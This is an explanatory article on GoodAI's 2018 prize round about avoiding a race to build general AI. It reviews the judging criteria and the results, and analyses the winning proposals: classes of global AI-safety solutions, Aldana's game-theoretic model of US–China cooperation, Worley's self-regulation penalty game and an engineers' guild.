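| Feasibility | How practical it is to carry out | 3 | 1 |
| Acceptance | How likely the parties involved are to agree to it | 3 | 1 |
| Integrity | How ethical it is, ideally putting nobody at a disadvantage | 3 | 3 |
| Novelty | Whether anyone has suggested it before | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 12 | 9 |

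If all five criteria count equally, the festival wins by three points, although it would do nothing about the race. It gains points on two criteria because it demands so little, which makes it easy to carry out and easy to accept. The treaty also loses points because the idea is familiar. Novelty made some sense as a criterion, since GoodAI wanted as diverse a pool of ideas as possible, but it is a poor guide to what would work.

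GoodAI stated no weights and set no minimum score for impact, so the published criteria allow this result. The judges discussed their scores before choosing the winners and would presumably have noticed if a festival ranked first, but requiring at least two points for impact would have been a more reliable safeguard.

### The verdict

GoodAI announced the results on 18 July 2018. The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution to all the possible pitfalls of a race. They still awarded the full $15,000, giving $3,000 to each of three top-scoring entries and $2,000 to each of three runners-up. The first round's jury had withheld its top prize when no entry convinced it.

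The verdict is a poor measure of the quality of the best proposals. Hardly anyone would expect a single essay to solve every problem of an AI race, and Rosa described the round as only a first stage for collecting ideas. The winners' scores on impact and feasibility would have been more useful, but Rosa gave no individual scores when he announced the winners.

### The Prague panel and the special issue

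GoodAI invited the winners to discuss their ideas at the Human-Level AI Conference in Prague, where it was the local host. More than 500 people attended, according to GoodAI's *HLAI Conference*. Five winners joined a panel there on 24 August 2018, with speakers from the United Nations, the American defence research agency DARPA and several universities.

A member of the audience asked what a scientist should do after discovering how to build an evil general AI. Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?* records five answers. Hava Siegelmann of DARPA wanted the scientist to publish at once, since others might find good uses for the discovery. The questioner then clarified that no good could ever come of it. Irakli Beridze of the United Nations and Ó hÉigeartaigh opposed publication. Alexey Turchin, one of the prize-winners, compared the system to a grenade, which one might entrust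 to a trained soldier but not to a small child. Tak Lo of Zeroth.ai offered to buy it, probably as a joke. The Tokyo participants had left open how much to publish about AI races, and the panel did not agree about dangerous research in general either.

Yampolskiy also invited the winners to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. He edited it with Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on emerging technologies. The printed edition, *Artificial Superintelligence* (2020), contains ten papers. Only one, by Turchin, David Denkenberger and Brian Patrick Green, has prize-winners among its authors. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who had attended the Tokyo workshop, contributed another paper. In their preface, the editors argued that coordination could let developers slow down when necessary, the step that Rosa and colleagues had left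 off their list.

Afanasjeva, Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong, the race model's first author, later helped write *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020), a white paper on coordination between great powers that grew out of a 2018 Foresight Institute meeting.

### The promised next round

When he announced the winners, Rosa said that GoodAI would continue to work on the AI race and would focus on concrete, measurable targets and on testing whether solutions were robust. He gave no examples of such targets, which would have been hard to choose because nobody can run an AI race several times to see which policy prevents a disaster. Organisers could have measured something more modest, such as how many companies signed a pledge, or whether players in a simulated race kept a safety agreement when they had reasons to break it.

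The next round does not appear to have taken place, since GoodAI now describes the Challenge as "comprised of two rounds".

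## The six prize-winning proposals

The three highest-scoring entries in the AI race round won $3,000 each:

- *Solving the Artificial Intelligence Race*, by Kesavan Athimoolam
- *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger
- *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, by Ehrik Aldana

The runners-up won $2,000 each:

- *Framework for managing risks related to emergence of AI/AGI*, by David Klimek
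- *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation*, by Gordon Worley
- *The AI Engineers' Guild*, by Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho

This is the list Rosa announced, but GoodAI's results page also lists Klimek among the top entries, so he appears twice. That must be a mistake, because four prizes of $3,000 and three of $2,000 would total $18,000, not $15,000. The biography under his name in the top group is Denkenberger's, describing an engineering professor in Alaska who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, so the heading is probably wrong.

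Athimoolam, a freelancer, was trying to build his own general AI, with a biologically inspired design that people could inspect. He believed that deep learning would not lead to general AI, a view that recent advances have made harder to defend. Klimek, a business consultant with a computer science degree from Charles University in Prague, offered a framework for managing risks, one of the kinds of entry GoodAI had asked for.

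The other four proposals differ mainly in whether they would have to change the behaviour of everyone, rival states, companies, or individual engineers.

### Making every AI safe

In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which would ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. A company that works out how to make its own AI do what people want has found only a local solution, because a careless competitor could still release a dangerous AI a month later. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that most proposals are local, including alignment (giving an AI the right goals) and boxing (cutting it off from the outside world).

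A local solution can become global if every developer adopts it under an international agreement. It can also do so if the first AI built with it becomes powerful enough to control all the others. Turchin and Denkenberger sort global solutions into four classes, according to how many advanced AIs there would be and how people would relate to them:

- **No AI:** governments ban the technology, or something else prevents anyone from building it.
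- **One AI:** the first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of any others.
- **Many AIs:** a network of AIs keeps the balance of power and stops any member from taking over.
- **Humans inside AI:** people augment themselves with AI or become part of it.

They considered the first class "essentially of purely theoretical interest". A ban would need inspectors, and stronger means of enforcement if a country refused to comply. They imagined a United Nations agency similar to the one that monitors nuclear programmes, but concluded it would have to act so quickly and forcefully that it would amount to a world government. No country would support that based on theory alone, so they thought a ban would become possible only after a spectacular AI accident.

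Governments could instead restrict something that AI developers need. The scarcest input was chip factories, which numbered about 200, but Turchin and Denkenberger thought the world probably already had enough computers to build a powerful AI. They didn't expect an ordinary economic slump to help either, since the 2008 recession had no measurable effect on the speed of AI development. They rejected war and sabotage as impractical and morally unacceptable. Even a successful attack would probably only delay AI until people rebuilt their industries.

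Serious advocates now argue against building general AI. Aguirre's book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025) devotes a chapter to how to avoid building it. Supporters of a ban disagree about what would make one politically possible. Some, like Turchin and Denkenberger, think accidents could, while others hope that workers who lose their jobs to automation will demand a ban. They face stronger opposition than they would have in 2018. Aguirre writes that AI has become the core strategy of many of the world's largest companies, which invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in it.

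The "one AI" class requires much less agreement because a single developer could carry it out, but this also makes it dangerous. If governments believe that the first AI will let its owner take over the world, they have a strong reason to turn AI into a weapon. Turchin and Denkenberger were more sympathetic to a large joint project that would bring the best researchers together, as the Manhattan Project did for the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists checked whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, while the later Soviet and Indian programmes took less care. A project years ahead of everyone else would also have time to work on safety. Turchin and Denkenberger thought Google might already have a lead of one or two years.

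Three nuclear programmes are not much evidence, and the argument holds only while the leader is far ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions.

Another possibility is an "AI Nanny", a system that monitors the world for dangerous AIs but does not improve itself. Turchin and Denkenberger expected it to leave civilisation much as it is now, with extra benefits such as cures for diseases. They considered both this outcome and a world with no advanced AI acceptable. They also suggested smaller measures that would make a good first AI more likely, such as selling safety tools as a service. The Prague workshop's safety helpline would have done something similar for free.

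The peer-reviewed version, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019), appeared in the special issue that grew out of the round. Its third author, Brian Patrick Green, works at a centre for applied ethics at Santa Clara University. The paper kept the four classes but added the thesis that some local solutions cannot spread to the whole world ethically and safely. A developer should therefore consider how a method would spread before choosing it. For example, a method that protects people only if its AI controls all other AIs would commit the developer to taking over the world.

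Turchin and colleagues suggest two approaches that might spread more safely. Humans and AIs could work in teams, or superintelligence could be provided as a collection of services instead of a single agent with its own goals, as Eric Drexler proposes. They leave the final choice open because it depends on unknowns such as how fast AI progresses. The new thesis makes the paper more useful, because a company that can control only its own AI gets little guidance from a list of global solutions.

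### When would two rival states cooperate?

An international agreement is the least violent way to make a local solution global, but governments have to want one and then keep to it. Aldana, a Yale political science graduate, tried to work out when two rivals would do both. He expected governments to take control of advanced AI for national security reasons, and he thought the United States and China were the most likely to develop it first.

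His theory is based on four factors: how much each state would value a beneficial AI, how much it fears a harmful one, how capable it thinks each side is, and how an agreement would distribute the benefits. All four are perceptions, so two states can see the same race differently.

Write b for the value of a beneficial AI to one of the states, h for the damage from a harmful one, and d for the state's share of the benefits under the agreement. Let p be the probability that a project produces a beneficial AI and q the probability that it produces a harmful one. The state's payoffs then depend on three quantities:

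- J = p(joint) × b × d − q(joint) × h, the value to it of the joint project
- S = p(own) × b − q(own) × h, the value to it of its own separate project
- R = q(rival) × h, the harm it expects from its rival's separate project

If both states cooperate, each gets J. If one secretly runs its own project while the other cooperates, the first gets J + S and the second gets J − R. If both run their own projects, each gets S − R.

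In one of Aldana's examples, each state thinks that either side alone has a 70% chance of producing a beneficial AI and a 30% chance of producing a harmful one. Together they would improve the odds to 75% and 25% and split the benefits equally. He sets b at 13 and h at 7. The top row of the table shows the results, and the other rows show how they change if both states fear a harmful AI more and all else stays the same.

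| Perceived harm (h) | Both cooperate | Cheat a cooperating rival | Cooperate with a cheating rival | Both go it alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | Deadlock |
| 15 | 1.1 | 5.7 | −3.4 | 0.1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 40 | −5.1 | −8.0 | −17.1 | −14.9 | Stag Hunt |

In Deadlock, both states prefer a race to an agreement, so diplomats can do little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both would be better off with an agreement, but each gains by breaking it whatever the other does, so they need inspections and some way to punish cheating. In a Stag Hunt, each state wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to act alone if it doesn't. Assurances matter most here, and Aldana suggested that a leader could make a dramatic public statement about the danger and offer to negotiate.

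In a fourth game, Chicken, a race is the worst outcome for both players, but each hopes the other will give way. Aldana expected this game to be rare in AI development, where states have many opportunities to coordinate.

He did not say which game the United States and China are playing. His main advice was to change the game by convincing the public and political leaders that AI could be catastrophic. The table is consistent with this advice, since greater fear of harm is enough to turn Deadlock into a Stag Hunt. But those leaders may hear talk of a race first. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which shared a best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics, examines the risk that such talk will encourage developers to cut corners.

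The formulas also imply, oddly, that a more generous share of the benefits would do nothing to discourage cheating. A state that cheats a cooperating rival gains S, which does not depend on d, because Aldana lets the cheat keep its full share of the joint project. A larger share would discourage cheating somewhat if the agreement cut off any state it caught.

Aldana also wrongly calls cooperation the dominant strategy in a Stag Hunt, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. A state that expects its rival to cheat does better by going it alone. With these formulas, two states in the same position face a Stag Hunt only if they expect even the joint project to do more harm than good. Every payoff in the bottom row of the table is negative. Both states would then do best to build nothing, which is Turchin and Denkenberger's "no AI" class, but Aldana does not give them that choice.

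He acknowledged that a third country could complicate matters, that nobody can measure perceptions precisely, and that real states make these decisions repeatedly. Repetition could help, because a state that cheats one year may lose its partner's cooperation the next.

### Worley's $2 trillion penalty

Worley applied similar reasoning to companies. He proposed a self-regulatory organisation, a voluntary body that an industry sets up to make and enforce rules for its own members. He summarised the argument in *Avoiding AI Races Through Self-Regulation* (Worley, 2018), which he posted on a forum in March 2018 while the round was still open, and set it out more formally that October.

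In the October paper *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, Worley imagines two companies that each spend $1 trillion to develop general AI for a market worth $4 trillion. If one company finishes first, it takes the whole market and makes a $3 trillion profit, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, they split the market and each makes a $1 trillion profit. The companies can agree to finish together and concentrate on safety, but either can pretend to cooperate and secretly race.

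One company's profits, in trillions of dollars, are then:

| | The other cooperates | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| It races | 3 | 1 |
| It races and pays a penalty of 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Without a penalty, a company earns $2 trillion more by racing than by cooperating, whatever its competitor does. A penalty of more than $2 trillion for racing therefore makes cooperation the better choice.

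The two companies earn as much when both race as when both cooperate. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are worse off if neither cooperates, but here the loss falls on everyone else. Worley assumed that companies always ignore safety when they race, and he treated the loss to humanity as infinite.

Grace (2023) questions this kind of model, arguing that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. A company destroyed by its own AI would not collect the $3 trillion. If its managers thought this likely, they would have a selfish reason to slow down, and a much smaller penalty might be enough. Aldana's theory allows for this because it counts the harm a state expects from its own AI, but in Worley's game the companies' profits are the same whether or not the AI is safe.

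Worley listed five ways in which the organisation could make racing less attractive:

- inspections to show each company that the other is cooperating
- financial penalties written into contracts
- public campaigns against companies that race
- sharing of discoveries between members
- the compulsory shutdown of any AI that a company built in breach of the agreement

He thought it would take several of these together to reach $2 trillion, and even that figure holds only if inspectors catch every cheat. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed $4 trillion, the value of the entire market, and a company that had just lost the race could hardly pay that much.

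Governments could also make winning less valuable. The World Economic Forum (2019) published a proposal to use taxes and public procurement (what governments buy from private companies) to make competition less intense. In Worley's game, the advantage of racing is always half the value of the market, so a tax that took half of all sales would reduce the necessary penalty from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. It would also leave companies that tied with no profit. When the article appeared, such a tax would have had little opposition because few if any groups seemed to be investing in superhuman AI, which is no longer the case.

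Worley raised several objections to his own idea. The organisation might keep qualified researchers out of the field, give the impression that more was being done about safety than was the case, create the wrong incentives, or draw money away from technical research. He still thought it would do more good than harm if it was well managed.

A reader of *Avoiding AI Races Through Self-Regulation* asked what would happen if nine out of ten developers joined and the tenth carried on without oversight. Staying out might even help the tenth win, since no restrictions would slow it down. Worley replied that members could share patents and trade secrets, or act as a cartel and lock outsiders out of the market. Shared research would be a real incentive to join, but a cartel of the largest AI companies would probably face problems under competition law. It could also lead to the outcome GoodAI worries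 about, in which a few people keep the benefits of AI for themselves.

In November 2018 Worley published a more doubtful revision. He observed that industries tend to regulate themselves when they fear that governments will otherwise do it. The public was then more worried about biased algorithms than about human extinction and was not pressing for laws on general AI, so he did not expect an organisation founded at that time to attract members. Self-regulation also had a mixed record. It had worked well enough in advertising to replace some government rules, but in finance governments had been taking over since the 2008 crisis.

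He also replaced his round numbers with estimates, but these contain two mistakes. He put the combined output of the G20 countries at $64 billion when it is in the tens of trillions, which makes his market for general AI about a thousand times too small. He also gave each company a profit of $87.5 billion if they tie. By his own figures, each would spend $585 billion to earn half of a $760 billion market, and lose $205 billion. Neither mistake affects the logic of the original game, but the new penalty of $380 billion is no more realistic than the old one.

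Worley named ten organisations that might take on the role, including the Partnership on AI and the Future of Life Institute. Most were research centres or advocacy groups with no authority over companies. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is closer to what he had in mind because its members are developers. But its founders set it up to share research and good practice, and did not give it the power to fine a member or shut down its AI.

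### A guild for AI engineers

Worley warned that his organisation might become a "guild", but Stuttard and Slabukho openly proposed one. Stuttard, a member of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, lives in Prague and writes novels, screenplays and video games, often science fiction. According to GoodAI, the genre inspired him and a writing student to enter the contest.

If enough engineers belonged to a guild with strict safety rules, they could refuse dangerous work at any company, even one that had not joined any agreement. An association of companies lacks this kind of influence. The guild could act without waiting for governments to pass a law or for companies to give up a lead voluntarily.

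The difficulty is getting engineers to join. Worley notes that the American associations for doctors and lawyers act almost as official regulators of their professions, but that the existing associations for computing professionals are unpopular outside universities because people in industry see little benefit in membership. Unlike lawyers, who have to stop practising if they lose their licence, programmers have never needed one to train an AI.
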